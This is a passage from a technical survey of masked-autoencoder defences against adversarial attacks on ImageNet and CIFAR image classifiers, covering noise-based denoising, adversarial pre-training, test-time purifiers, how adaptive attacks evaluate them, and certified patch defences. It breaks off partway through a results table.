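Unlike many tests of filters, these attacks had access to the gradients of the whole pipeline, including the decoder. The random noise makes such attacks difficult because an attacker who computes a gradient for one draw of the noise learns how to defeat that draw, but the defender will use another. The standard solution is to average the gradient over many draws at every step, as Lecuyer and colleagues did when attacking PixelDP.

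You and colleagues mention no such averaging for their ten-step PGD attack. They also used AutoAttack's "rand" version, which averages over draws and is meant for randomised defences, but they don't give the number of draws. At σ = 70, accuracy was 11 points lower under this attack than under PGD, so the PGD figure for that setting overstates the robustness.

They also tried giving the attacker the exact noise in advance, with a smaller perturbation limit of 2/255. Robust accuracy then hardly rose as σ increased, and it peaked much lower than when the noise was secret, though still above the undefended classifier's accuracy. So the decoder removes some of the perturbation, but much of the benefit of heavy noise comes from the attacker not knowing the exact noise.

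A defender may legitimately keep that secret, but an attacker who averages over enough draws needs it less. Heavier noise makes each gradient less informative, so the attacker needs more draws at σ = 140 than at σ = 70. Some of the ten-point advantage of σ = 140 under AutoAttack may therefore come from an attack that averaged over too few draws. Raising the number of draws and steps until accuracy stops falling would test this.

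AutoAttack isn't always a harder test than PGD for defences with random steps at test time. For the defence in *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), PGD with averaging gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, so the paper reports the PGD figures. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust classifiers, generally excludes defences of this kind because the random steps often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

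Noise of 140 steps also hides a perturbation of four steps less well than those numbers suggest. A perturbation that changes every value by 4/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. Random noise spreads over all 150,528 dimensions, and its standard deviation in the direction of the perturbation is only 0.55, so the perturbation is 11 times as large as the noise in that direction. It easily survives the noise, and the defence depends on the decoder not mistaking it for part of the picture.

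### From one noisy copy to a vote

De³ classifies a single noisy copy of each image, so the same image can get different labels on different draws of the noise. If a perturbed image gets the right label on 80% of draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong label. Robust accuracy measured on one draw per image does not capture the effect of repeated attempts.

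A vote over many noisy copies of each image would largely remove the problem. It would also turn the pipeline into denoised smoothing and give each image a certified radius without retraining. You et al. report robust accuracy but no certified radii.

But such a certificate could not confirm their results at 4/255. With σ = 140 and 10,000 copies, the largest possible ℓ2 radius is about 1.76, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.2/255.

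The system might do fairly well at small radii. It labels 70.69% of clean images correctly from a single noisy copy of each at σ = 0.55, while DMAE's ViT-Base reaches 73.0% with a full vote at the slightly lower σ = 0.5. Fine-tuning the classifier on images reconstructed at the vote's noise level would probably help, as it did for the diffusion pipelines.

### Masked pre-training before adversarial training

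You et al. also tested pre-training as a starting point for adversarial training. They trained each ViT-Base for 20 epochs on images perturbed by five-step PGD, which took about as long as training their own defence.

| Starting weights | Defence | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Adversarial training | 56.97% | 24.25% | 19.50% |
| MAE | Adversarial training | 69.67% | 39.65% | 34.56% |
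| NIM-MAE | Adversarial training | 69.28% | 39.97% | 34.84% |
| NIM-MAE | De³, σ = 140 | 70.69% | 39.82% | 33.70% |

Starting from MAE weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 15 points. Starting from NIM-MAE weights was no better, since the 0.28-point difference between the two on 5,000 images is well within chance. Replacing the mask with noise therefore helps only if the defender keeps the decoder.

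The 15 points overstate the value of masked pre-training, because 20 epochs is very little training for a vision transformer that starts from random weights. In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran a longer comparison with a smaller network, a ViT-Small with 22 million parameters.

| Pre-training | Adversarial fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One-step PGD, 100 epochs | 66.02% | 31.40% |
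| Clean labelled images | One-step PGD, 100 epochs | 67.04% | 33.70% |
| MAE | One-step PGD, 100 epochs | 69.98% | 35.64% |
| MIMIR | One-step PGD, 100 epochs | 71.02% | 37.22% |
| MIMIR | Two-step PGD, 100 epochs | 70.78% | 38.16% |
| MIMIR | Two-step APGD, 100 epochs | 68.78% | 42.86% |
| MIMIR | Two-step APGD, 300 epochs | 71.00% | 46.10% |

Here MAE pre-training adds 4.2 points over no pre-training and 1.9 points over ordinary pre-training with labels. MIMIR adds another 1.6. The later rows show that fine-tuning matters more. With the same pre-trained encoder, switching to APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and training for longer together add nearly nine points.

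MIMIR is a masked autoencoder that trains on attacked images. For each image, a one-step attack perturbs the visible patches so as to increase the reconstruction error, and the decoder has to output the clean image anyway. With z for the encoder's output, the loss is

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ·I(x + δ, z),

up to a constant factor, where x̂ is the reconstruction. I is the mutual information, which measures how much z reveals about the attacked image x + δ.

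Xu and colleagues justify the second term with a bound. Let F be an ordinary classifier that the attack fools, and let q be the probability that F gives the attacked image and its reconstruction different labels. With K classes,

I(x + δ, z) ≥ H(F(x + δ)) − H(q) − q·log(K − 1),

where the first H is the entropy of the labels of the attacked images, and H(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. For ten equally common labels, the right-hand side falls from 3.3 bits at q = 0 to zero at q = 0.9. Low mutual information therefore forces the reconstruction's label away from the attacker's.

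An encoder that discards everything would also reach q = 0.9, so preserving the picture depends mostly on the reconstruction error. Xu and colleagues set λ to only 0.00001. In a CIFAR-10 test with a very small transformer, attacking the images raised accuracy under PGD from 42.31% to 46.28%, and the mutual-information term raised it to 47.60%.

MIMIR's benefit on ImageNet depends on the architecture. The table compares MIMIR with the best earlier result Xu and colleagues list for each network.

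| Network | Earlier result, AutoAttack | With MIMIR | Fine-tuning epochs, earlier and MIMIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 50.30% | 54.28% | 300 and 300 |
| ViT-Base with convolutional input layers | 54.66% | 55.08% | 250 and 300 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60% | 48.76% | 300 and 300 |
| Swin-B | 56.16% | 55.90% | 300 and 150 |
| Swin-L | 59.56% | 59.68% | 300 and 100 |

Only the plain ViT-Base gains much. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and Swin is a transformer that compares patches within local windows. Both designs build in some of the spatial structure of images, which a plain vision transformer has to learn. For the Swin networks, pre-training mainly shortened the fine-tuning.

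Even the four-point gain for the ViT-Base may overstate MIMIR's advantage. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists a ViT-Base that reached 53.5% without pre-trained weights. Xu and colleagues' comparison does not include this result, which would reduce MIMIR's lead to 0.8 points.

MIMIR uses no filter and no noise at test time, so its AutoAttack figures are easier to trust than those for De³. Xu and colleagues also designed two attacks. One added the mutual-information term to PGD and lowered a ViT-Base's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.14% to 57.85%. The other was meant to push the encoder's features away from those of the clean image, and was much weaker than plain PGD. Xu and colleagues cite De³ as related work but don't include it in their ImageNet comparison, so their paper isn't a second test of it.

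### Adversarial images in pre-training only

Adversarial pre-training predates the masked autoencoder. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020) pre-trained networks on perturbed images with tasks such as predicting an image's rotation, then fine-tuned them adversarially. Clean accuracy was 1.97% higher and robust accuracy 0.74% lower than when training on both tasks at once. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) alternates ordinary masked images with adversarial ones during pre-training. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (2024) also reconstructs masked adversarial images, but reports results on images smaller than ImageNet's.

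Training would take much less compute if adversarial pre-training made the later adversarial fine-tuning unnecessary. *AEMIM* (2024) fine-tunes on clean images only, and reports that its network withstands strong attacks much better than an ordinary masked autoencoder but not as well as adversarially trained models. Xu and colleagues found almost no lasting effect. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on clean ImageNet images, a MIMIR ViT-Small kept 0.18% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.05% for MAE.

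### ImageNet robust accuracy in 2026

You et al. (2023) acknowledged that newer adversarial training methods performed much better than De³, and said they aimed to show the advantage of noise over masks. MIMIR's ViT-Base now outperforms De³ at σ = 140 on both measures, with 76.32% accuracy on clean images and 54.28% under AutoAttack.

RobustBench's ImageNet list has changed little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that it contains 30 models with an average AutoAttack accuracy of 46.69%, and that the newest dates from 2024. The best is a Swin-L with an added step called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. It scores 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on clean images. The 62.12% figure may be somewhat high, because a stronger attack lowered the accuracy of a MeanSparse model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list from 75.28% to 73.10%.

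In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) still treat adversarially trained Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L networks as the state of the art. These networks score 62.3% and 60.1%, respectively, on a sample of 1,000 images. The Swin-L appears to be the one that scores about 59.6% on RobustBench's 5,000 images, so small differences between papers can come from the choice of test images.

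The list omits a much higher result from Wang and colleagues, who in 2024 trained a vision transformer with one billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. The model reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images. It took about 12 times as much computation to train as the previous best model, a Swin-L trained on ImageNet alone.

To save computation, the adversarial training had a long first stage on reduced inputs and a short final stage on full-sized images. With a ViT-Base on ImageNet, masking 75% of the patches cut the first stage's computation to a quarter, but accuracy under PGD attack fell from 54.5% to 46.5%. Shrinking the images to 112×112 pixels saved as much computation and kept accuracy at 52.5%, so the first stage used smaller images rather than masked ones.

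## Masked autoencoders that purify images at test time

A masked autoencoder redraws hidden patches without seeing them, so it cannot copy a perturbation from those patches into the result. A simple purifier could therefore hide part of a suspicious image, redraw it from the rest, and repeat until it has replaced every patch. But an attacker can perturb the whole image, so each redrawn patch depends on other perturbed patches. An attacker who knows the purifier can also choose the perturbation for its effect on the redrawing. When You and colleagues masked and redrew images with an ordinary masked autoencoder, accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.58%.

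Two of the four purifiers below, IMPure and MAEP, pass the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image to the classifier. The other two, DRAM and AMRM-Pure, adjust the original pixels to reduce the reconstruction error.

### Classifying the redrawn image

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, designed IMPure to rebuild every patch from the others:

1. Divide the patches evenly into several subsets.
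2. Encode each subset separately, so that a perturbation in one cannot affect the features of another.
3. For each subset in turn, replace its features with mask tokens and have the decoder redraw it from the other subsets.
4. Combine the redrawn subsets into a complete image.

The autoencoder trains on perturbed images, with the clean originals as targets. One part of the loss compares pixels, and another compares the responses of VGG-19, a standard convolutional network. Before computing the second part, IMPure mixes the redrawn image x̂ with the perturbed image x_adv,

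x′ = u·x̂ + (1 − u)·x_adv,

using a random weight u between 0 and 1 for each patch. The autoencoder therefore has to produce patches that still lead to the right features when some of the perturbation remains. This mixing takes place only in training.

Liu and colleagues trained IMPure on ten ImageNet training photographs per class, perturbed with nine attacks at a limit of 16/255, and tested it on other photographs perturbed with the same attacks. They used only photographs that the undefended classifier labelled correctly. PGD reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 from 100% to 0.04%, and IMPure raised it to 75.00%. With IMPure, accuracy was 58.52% under the hardest attack and 87.30% on clean images. In a separate test on a ResNet-101, they trained IMPure on three attacks and tested it on four others, where accuracy ranged from 47.46% to 72.64%. In all these tests, the attacker knew the classifier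 but not the purifier.

The results also provide little evidence about hiding patches, because the final version of IMPure doesn't fully hide them. The researchers compared three ways of masking a patch: removing it, adding Gaussian noise to its pixels, and adding noise to its encoded features. Removal gave the lowest accuracy on clean images and under most attacks, although it did better than either kind of noise on the hardest attack. The final version combines both kinds of noise, so it is more like a denoising autoencoder than its description suggests.

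Their own analysis gives a reason to doubt partial masking. For a linear classifier with n inputs and an average weight of size m, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the score by about εmn. Halving the perturbation everywhere halves this shift, and so does removing it from half the image. With hundreds of thousands of pixel values, half the shift may still be enough to change the label. They conclude that a purifier has to remove the perturbation completely.

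MAEP, short for "masked autoencoder purifier", hides nothing at test time. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, train it by hiding half of each perturbed image and asking for the whole clean one. Their purification loss covers the visible patches, and the usual reconstruction loss covers the hidden ones. Both use absolute errors, so they add up to

‖x − g(f(M ⊙ x_adv))‖₁,

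where M keeps the visible patches and deletes the rest. Once trained, MAEP processes the complete image in a single pass.

Most of MAEP's robustness seems to come from the purification loss. A version that first learned masked reconstruction and only then learned to purify had 61.46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.73% for MAEP. DISCO, an earlier purifier trained with a purification loss and no mask, reached 85.33%, though it has a different architecture.

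Chen and Lu compared MAEP with several diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, which adds Gaussian noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 88.15% | 87.29% | 61.98% | 61.19% |
| DISCO | 89.26% | 85.33% | 69.78% | 76.91% |
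| MAEP | 92.30% | 88.73% | 73.67% | 76.22% |

On CIFAR-100, MAEP is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The higher figure can't be its worst-case accuracy, because an attacker could submit the clean images and reduce accuracy to 73.67%. MAEP did better on attacked images because Chen and Lu used a non-adaptive setting, which they consider practical. AutoAttack perturbed the images to fool the classifier alone, and MAEP had trained on similar perturbations.

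MAEP also works on pictures very different from its training images. When trained only on CIFAR-10, it gave a ResNet-50 70.62% accuracy on ImageNet photographs attacked at 4/255, compared with 73.94% when trained on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains only 32×32 pictures of ten classes, so an autoencoder can't learn much from it about how ImageNet's objects should look. MAEP has probably learned to remove the fine patterns that these attacks leave in small groups of pixels.

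### Lowering the reconstruction error

*Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (Tsai, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes DRAM, which uses a masked autoencoder trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. The researchers expected the autoencoder to predict hidden patches less accurately in attacked images. DRAM therefore compares its prediction errors with those for clean images, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of clean images, DRAM detected an average of 82% of attacked images across eight attacks, ranging from 57% for an ℓ2 attack to 98% for PGD at 16/255.

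To repair an image, DRAM looks for a small correction r that makes the image easier to reconstruct:

minimise L_rec(x_adv + r), with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε.

DRAM finds r with the same kind of small steps that PGD uses to attack. The paper prints the update with a plus sign, which would increase the error, so a reimplementation needs a minus sign. The repair raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.10% to 22.4%, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50's from 16.08% to 24.84%.

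*AMRM-Pure* repairs images in nearly the same way. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that perturbations too small to see can ruin a masked autoencoder's reconstruction, and they trace the damage to self-attention. In one photograph, for example, the decoder normally redraws the hole in a roll of tape using the surrounding patches and another, similar hole. After the attack, it relies on distant patches with different colours and shapes. Across 150 images, attention changed sharply at a perturbation size of only 0.01, or about 2.6/255, and the reconstruction error followed the same trend.

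The purifier repeats the update

x ← clip(x − λ·sign(∇L_rec(x))),

where λ is the step size and the clipping limits the total change. Besides the ordinary masked autoencoder, Dou and colleagues use MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained with masking. They also fine-tune both models on adversarial images made by attacking the purifier and classifier together, using the classification loss.

The next table gives their results under an ℓ∞ attack that they say uses exact gradients through the purifier. On CIFAR-10, they list DiffPure with a larger classifier than those in the other rows.

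| Purifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.50% | 42.20% | 77.51% | 30.15% |
| AMRM-Pure, masked autoencoder | 88.57% | 40.53% | 67.53% | 24.75% |
| Same, fine-tuned | 90.09% | 45.15% | 78.85% | 29.48% |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | 92.03% | 50.57% | 75.52% | 32.29% |
| Same, fine-tuned | 93.11% | 62.13% | 79.52% | 36.87% |

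The plain masked autoencoder does slightly worse than DiffPure on both datasets. MaskDiT does better, partly because of the purification method. When the researchers used MaskDiT as DiffPure does, adding noise and removing it, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.99%, compared with 50.57% when they lowered the reconstruction error.

The 62.13% for the fine-tuned MaskDiT depends heavily on the number of diffusion time steps. The figure was 51.34% with 20 steps, 62.13% with 25 and 58.22% with 30. If 25 was chosen by looking at the test images, the 62.13% is somewhat optimistic.

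### Is the masked autoencoder a cleaner or an alarm?

IMPure and MAEP use the masked autoencoder to clean images, while Dou and colleagues find it fragile. Differences in what each defence needs partly resolve this conflict. IMPure and MAEP need the reconstructed image to stay the same when the input is perturbed, but DRAM and AMRM-Pure need the reconstruction error to change, so fragility helps them.

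An ordinary masked autoencoder removes adversarial perturbations poorly because the visible patches still contain them. The shifts in attention suggest how a perturbation in one patch can spoil the reconstruction of another. DRAM's detection rates also support the finding, but they suggest that the damage is often modest, since more than 40% of images escaped detection under each of the two ℓ2 attacks. Dou and colleagues don't describe a comparison with random noise of the same size, so it isn't clear whether the autoencoder is especially sensitive to adversarial perturbations or to any fine noise.

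IMPure and MAEP were also trained on adversarial images paired with clean ones, which makes them better at removing the perturbations used in training and similar ones. That doesn't establish how well they would remove a perturbation aimed at the purifier itself.

The papers probably differ most in the attacks they use. With the plain masked autoencoder, AMRM-Pure reports 76% to 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three attacks that ignore the purifier, close to the figures that IMPure and MAEP report in their own tests. Accuracy is only 40.53% under the attack that uses gradients through the purifier.

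### How to attack a purifier

The early filters failed when attackers computed gradients through the filter and classifier together. Purifiers that take many steps make this harder, because storing every intermediate result for the gradient can require more memory than a GPU has. Researchers have used several ways around the problem:

- Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier but replaces its gradient with that of a simpler function, usually one that leaves the image unchanged.
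- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, and its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
- Gradient checkpointing stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others, which gives the full gradient at the cost of extra time.
- A surrogate process computes the gradient through a shortened version of the purifier.

If the purifier uses random masks or noise, the attacker also has to average gradients over many draws, as Lecuyer and colleagues did when attacking PixelDP. With this method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), the attack needs enough steps to find a good perturbation from noisy gradient estimates.

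In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) recommend PGD with EOT and gradients through the whole defence, or through a surrogate if memory runs out. They used 200 steps and 20 draws per step. The table gives their results for DiffPure, which show how much the choice of attack matters, and adds the non-adaptive result from Chen and Lu. Every row is for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

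| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 87.29% | Chen and Lu |
| BPDA | 81.45% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% | Lee and Kim |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |

Other purifiers lost more robust accuracy when the attack used gradients through the defence instead of BPDA. Accuracy dropped from 66.91% to 33.48% for ADP and from 75.59% to 24.06% for GDMP, both related to DiffPure, and from 47.18% to zero for DISCO. DISCO's result is a bad sign for MAEP, which uses DISCO's purification loss and also runs as a single pass that is easy to differentiate.

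*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), a second re-evaluation, also reports large drops in accuracy, from a claimed 70.64% to 55.96% for DiffPure and from 90.10% to 40.97% for GDMP. The two re-evaluations differ by 17 points on GDMP, so even a full-gradient attack may overestimate a purifier's robustness.

AutoAttack is a standard test for ordinary classifiers, but *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failures against diffusion purifiers to unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) raises a similar concern about randomness.

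Purifiers that optimise the image at test time, as DRAM and AMRM-Pure do, have a poor record. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defences that adapt the image or the network, and found that all nine papers had overestimated their robustness. For one purifier that lowered a self-supervised loss, accuracy under attack fell from 51.02% to 3.7%. For another, by Mao and colleagues, which corrected the image much as DRAM does but with a different self-supervised loss, it fell from 63.83% to 58.4%. This was slightly below the 59.4% that the same adversarially trained classifier reached without the purifier. Croce and colleagues also warn that BPDA's usual approximation can become weak when a purifier takes many steps.

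A proper attack takes a lot of computation. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, the attacker has to run the purifier 4,000 times for each image. Dou and colleagues report a running time of 31.51 seconds for AMRM-Pure with a masked autoencoder on ImageNet, using batches of 32. If that is the time per batch, the forward passes alone would take about 560 GPU-hours for an attack on 512 images. *ADBM* (2024), which uses the same number of steps and draws with gradient checkpointing, describes the computation as worthwhile.

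Not all recent papers attack with full gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports attacks that ignore the purifier separately from attacks that account for it, so it is clear what each figure measures, and it even gives the attacker the random seed. But the attacks that account for the purifier still use BPDA, which Lee and Kim found much too weak against several purifiers when they re-evaluated them.

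### Which of the four results meet the standard

Only AMRM-Pure reports an attack of the recommended kind. None of the four systems is certified. AMRM-Pure's theorems concern attention, reconstruction error and the purifier's convergence, and none guarantees that the classifier's label will stay the same.

| System | Trained on adversarial images | Attack with gradients through the purifier | Averaging over draws | Meets the standard |
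|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPure | Yes | No | None reported | No |
| MAEP | Yes | No | None reported | No |
| DRAM | No | No | None reported | No |
| AMRM-Pure | Only when fine-tuned | Yes, 200 steps | 20 draws per step | Yes, with a question about the gradients |

Tsai and colleagues did test an attacker who knew about DRAM. The attack looked for an image x′ that maximised

L_cls(x′) − λ·L_rec(x′),

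where L_cls is the classification loss. A larger λ favours images that the autoencoder can reconstruct well. The attack became weaker as λ grew, and they concluded that DRAM withstands adaptive attacks. But the attack measures the classification loss before the repair, and what matters is the label afterwards. If r(x′) is the correction that DRAM would make, the attacker should maximise L_cls(x′ + r(x′)), with gradients through the steps that produce r.

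The AMRM-Pure paper provides evidence that this omission matters, using a similar attack that balances the two losses. With 90% of the weight on classification, the unmodified MaskDiT version kept 87.24% accuracy, while the attack through the purifier reduced it to 50.57%, apparently on the same dataset. DRAM's 22.4% under AutoAttack could drop substantially under an attack like that.

The masked-autoencoder version of AMRM-Pure had 78.89% accuracy under BPDA but 40.53% under the exact-gradient attack, and it is unclear why. Its update uses the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Taken literally, the exact gradient through each step is therefore the same as if the step had left the image unchanged. That is also BPDA's usual approximation, so the two attacks should give similar results. Dou and colleagues don't say whether they replaced the sign with a smoother function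 or whether the attacks differed in some other way. An attack with a better approximation might lower the accuracy below 40.53%.

The comparison with adversarial training also depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack, the fine-tuned MaskDiT version reaches 75.83% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.35% for the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison. PGD with EOT lowers the purifier's accuracy to 62.13%. The standard error on 512 images is about two points, so the two defences are roughly level on robust accuracy, and the purifier is two points more accurate on clean images. The adversarially trained classifier used a million extra training images and AMRM-Pure used none, but the classifier needs only one pass to label an image.

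On ImageNet, adversarial training gives much higher accuracy under attack than purification does at the same perturbation size. MIMIR's ViT-Base has 54.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 36.87% for the best version of AMRM-Pure, which protects a ResNet-101.

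## Certified defence against adversarial patches with a masked autoencoder

Masking did not give the purifiers provable robustness because the attacker could change every pixel. An adversarial patch changes only one small region, so a single mask can cover every change. *ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) uses this to build a certified defence, with a classifier that starts from He and colleagues' masked autoencoder.

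In a patch attack, the attacker chooses a square of at most p×p pixels anywhere in the image and can set the pixels inside it to any values, but cannot change the rest of the image. The usual example is a printed sticker on a road sign. The altered area is small, but the change can be conspicuous. A 32×32 square covers 2% of a 224×224 image. These adversarial patches are different from the 16×16-pixel patches that a vision transformer turns into tokens.

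### Proof by enumeration

A 32×32 square has 37,249 possible positions in a 224×224 image. The proof only has to account for these positions, not the vastly larger number of ways to fill the square.

Take a small image of 6×6 cells and an adversarial patch of 2×2 cells. With the method that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use to choose masks, nine masks of 3×3 cells are enough. Each mask covers columns 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6:

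| Columns of the adversarial patch | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask columns that hide it | 1–3 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 or 4–6 | 4–6 |

The rows work the same way, so for each of the 25 possible positions at least one mask hides the whole adversarial patch.

The defence classifies the image nine times, once under each mask. Suppose all nine labels for the clean photograph are "dog", and the attacker then fills columns 3–4 of rows 1–2. The mask over columns 3–5 and rows 1–3 hides everything the attacker changed, so the masked image is the same as before the attack and its label is still "dog".

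In the worst case, the attacker controls the other eight answers. If the attacker changes them all to "cat", the nine answers disagree and the defence raises an alarm. The attacker can avoid the alarm only by leaving all nine answers at "dog", in which case the attack has not changed the prediction.

With f for the classifier and M₁ to Mₙ for the masks, the defence returns the label a if

f(M₁ ⊙ x) = f(M₂ ⊙ x) = … = f(Mₙ ⊙ x) = a,

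and raises an alarm otherwise. The guarantee holds for any classifier, even if the attacker knows all its parameters. Unlike Gaussian smoothing, it involves no random sampling and so has no failure probability.

### Detection and recovery

The example shows certified detection, which guarantees an alarm whenever an attack changes the answer. Certified recovery guarantees that the defence still returns the right answer. With eight votes for "cat" and one for "dog", the defence can detect a problem, but a majority vote would return the wrong answer, "cat".

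Detection is enough if a person can take over after an alarm. But Xiang and colleagues point out that in a driverless car, an attacker could disable the system by setting off alarms.

Certified detection accuracy is the share of clean test images that get the correct label under every mask. If a clean image gets different labels under different masks, the defence raises a false alarm and rejects the image. The difference between clean and certified accuracy is therefore the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but the defence rejects.

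### Why masked pre-training helps

Certified detection and certified recovery both depend on the classifier being right when part of the image is missing, and masked pre-training already hides three quarters of the image. Detecting a 32×32 adversarial patch requires hiding only a 3×3 block of the 196 tokens at a time. Recovery by voting is harder and can leave as few as 28 tokens visible.

Skipping the hidden tokens also makes a transformer faster than a convolutional network in this kind of defence. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in a defence that classifies many narrow strips of each image. A ViT-Base took 31.5 seconds for 1,024 images, while a Wide-ResNet of similar size took 694.5 seconds. The transformer was also more accurate on the strips. Salman and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, since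 a convolutional network combines distant parts of an image only gradually.

### Detection on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested detection without further training on masked images or adversarial patches. The table compares their results with those of *PatchCensor* (2021), an earlier defence based on the same rule. DeiT is a vision transformer of the same size, trained on labelled images with heavy augmentation. Clean accuracy is 81.8% for PatchCensor, 81.9% for DeiT and 83.7% for the masked autoencoder (MAE).

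| Largest adversarial patch | Share of image | PatchCensor | ViP with DeiT | ViP with MAE | ViP with MAE, band masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17×17 | 0.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 74.5% |
| 33×33 | 2.2% | 67.2% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 70.6% |
| 49×49 | 4.8% | 61.9% | 67.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% |
| 65×65 | 8.4% | 56.4% | 63.2% | 67.2% | 61.6% |
| 81×81 | 13.1% | 50.5% | 58.6% | 62.9% | 56.8% |
| 97×97 | 18.8% | 44.1% | 53.8% | 58.4% | 52.1% |
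| 113×113 | 25.4% | 37.1% | 48.4% | 53.4% | 46.7% |

ViP's gain over PatchCensor grows from 5.7 points at the smallest size to 16.3 at the largest. Masked pre-training accounts for only part of this gain. At the largest size, switching to DeiT adds 11.3 points, even though DeiT's clean accuracy is almost the same as PatchCensor's. Li and colleagues attribute DeiT's improvement to data augmentation. Switching from DeiT to MAE adds the remaining 5.0 points.

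The last column shows results for masks that run the full height of the image, so they only have to slide sideways. For the smallest adversarial patches, these masks cut the time per image from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds but lower certified accuracy by 3.2 points.

False alarms become common at large patch sizes. With MAE and square masks, the gap between clean and certified accuracy is 9.1 percentage points for patches up to 33×33 and 30.3 for patches up to 113×113. At the larger size, more than a third of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly would set off the alarm.

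### Two adversarial patches

If two adversarial patches are far apart, a mask large enough to hide both could cover nearly the whole image. Li and colleagues make a smaller mask sufficient by treating opposite edges of the image as joined, so that a mask sliding off the right side reappears on the left. On a ring of 14 tokens, the shorter distance between the patches is never more than 7 tokens. A square mask whose side is 7 tokens plus the width of one patch can therefore always hide both.

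Two patches that each touch 2×2 tokens require a 9×9 mask, which hides 41% of the image. Two that each touch 6×6 tokens require a 13×13 mask, which hides 86%. ViP with MAE certifies detection for 42.0% of images with two patches of up to 17×17 pixels, compared with 35.5% for DeiT and 22.2% for an ordinary vision transformer. With MAE, the rate falls to 33.3% for patches of up to 33×33 pixels and 4.8% for patches of up to 81×81.

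These were the first detection certificates for two patches on ImageNet, but Xiang and colleagues had already reported 45.8% certified recovery with PatchCleanser on 500 images, against two patches of 1% each. ViP's comparable figure is 33.3%, for detection, which is easier than recovery. PatchCleanser uses a separate small mask for each patch, which hides much less of the image but requires many more mask combinations.

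### Recovery by voting

For recovery, ViP uses the voting method of Salman and colleagues. Each vote comes from a vertical strip 19 pixels wide, with the rest of the image hidden. There are 224 strips, one starting at each column and wrapping round the edge. An adversarial patch m pixels wide overlaps at most

Δ = m + 19 − 1

of them, or 50 when m is 32. In the worst case, all 50 votes move from the leading label to the runner-up, so the leader is safe if it is ahead by more than 2Δ = 100 votes. If "dog" leads "cat" by 170 to 40, the attacker can only narrow the vote to 120 to 90. If it leads by 150 to 60, the result could become 100 to 110, and there is no certificate.

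Small square windows would work badly because, by Li and colleagues' estimate, a 32×32-pixel adversarial patch could affect about 40% of them. The leading class would then need a margin of about 80% of all votes, compared with about 45% with strips.

PatchCleanser instead recovers the label with a second round of masks. In the 6×6 example, the defence takes the one mask that led to the prediction "dog" and adds each of the nine masks to it in turn. That mask already hides the adversarial patch, so all nine predictions are "dog" and the defence returns that label.

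If the first mask leaves the adversarial patch visible and the classifier gives a wrong label, that label will fail the test, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and the classifier will then return the correct label, "dog". The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks.

The next table gives certified recovery on ImageNet. The voting methods use square patches 24, 32 and 40 pixels wide, which cover roughly the 1%, 2% and 3% of the image given in the headings.

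| Defence | Clean | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips, Wide-ResNet | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% |
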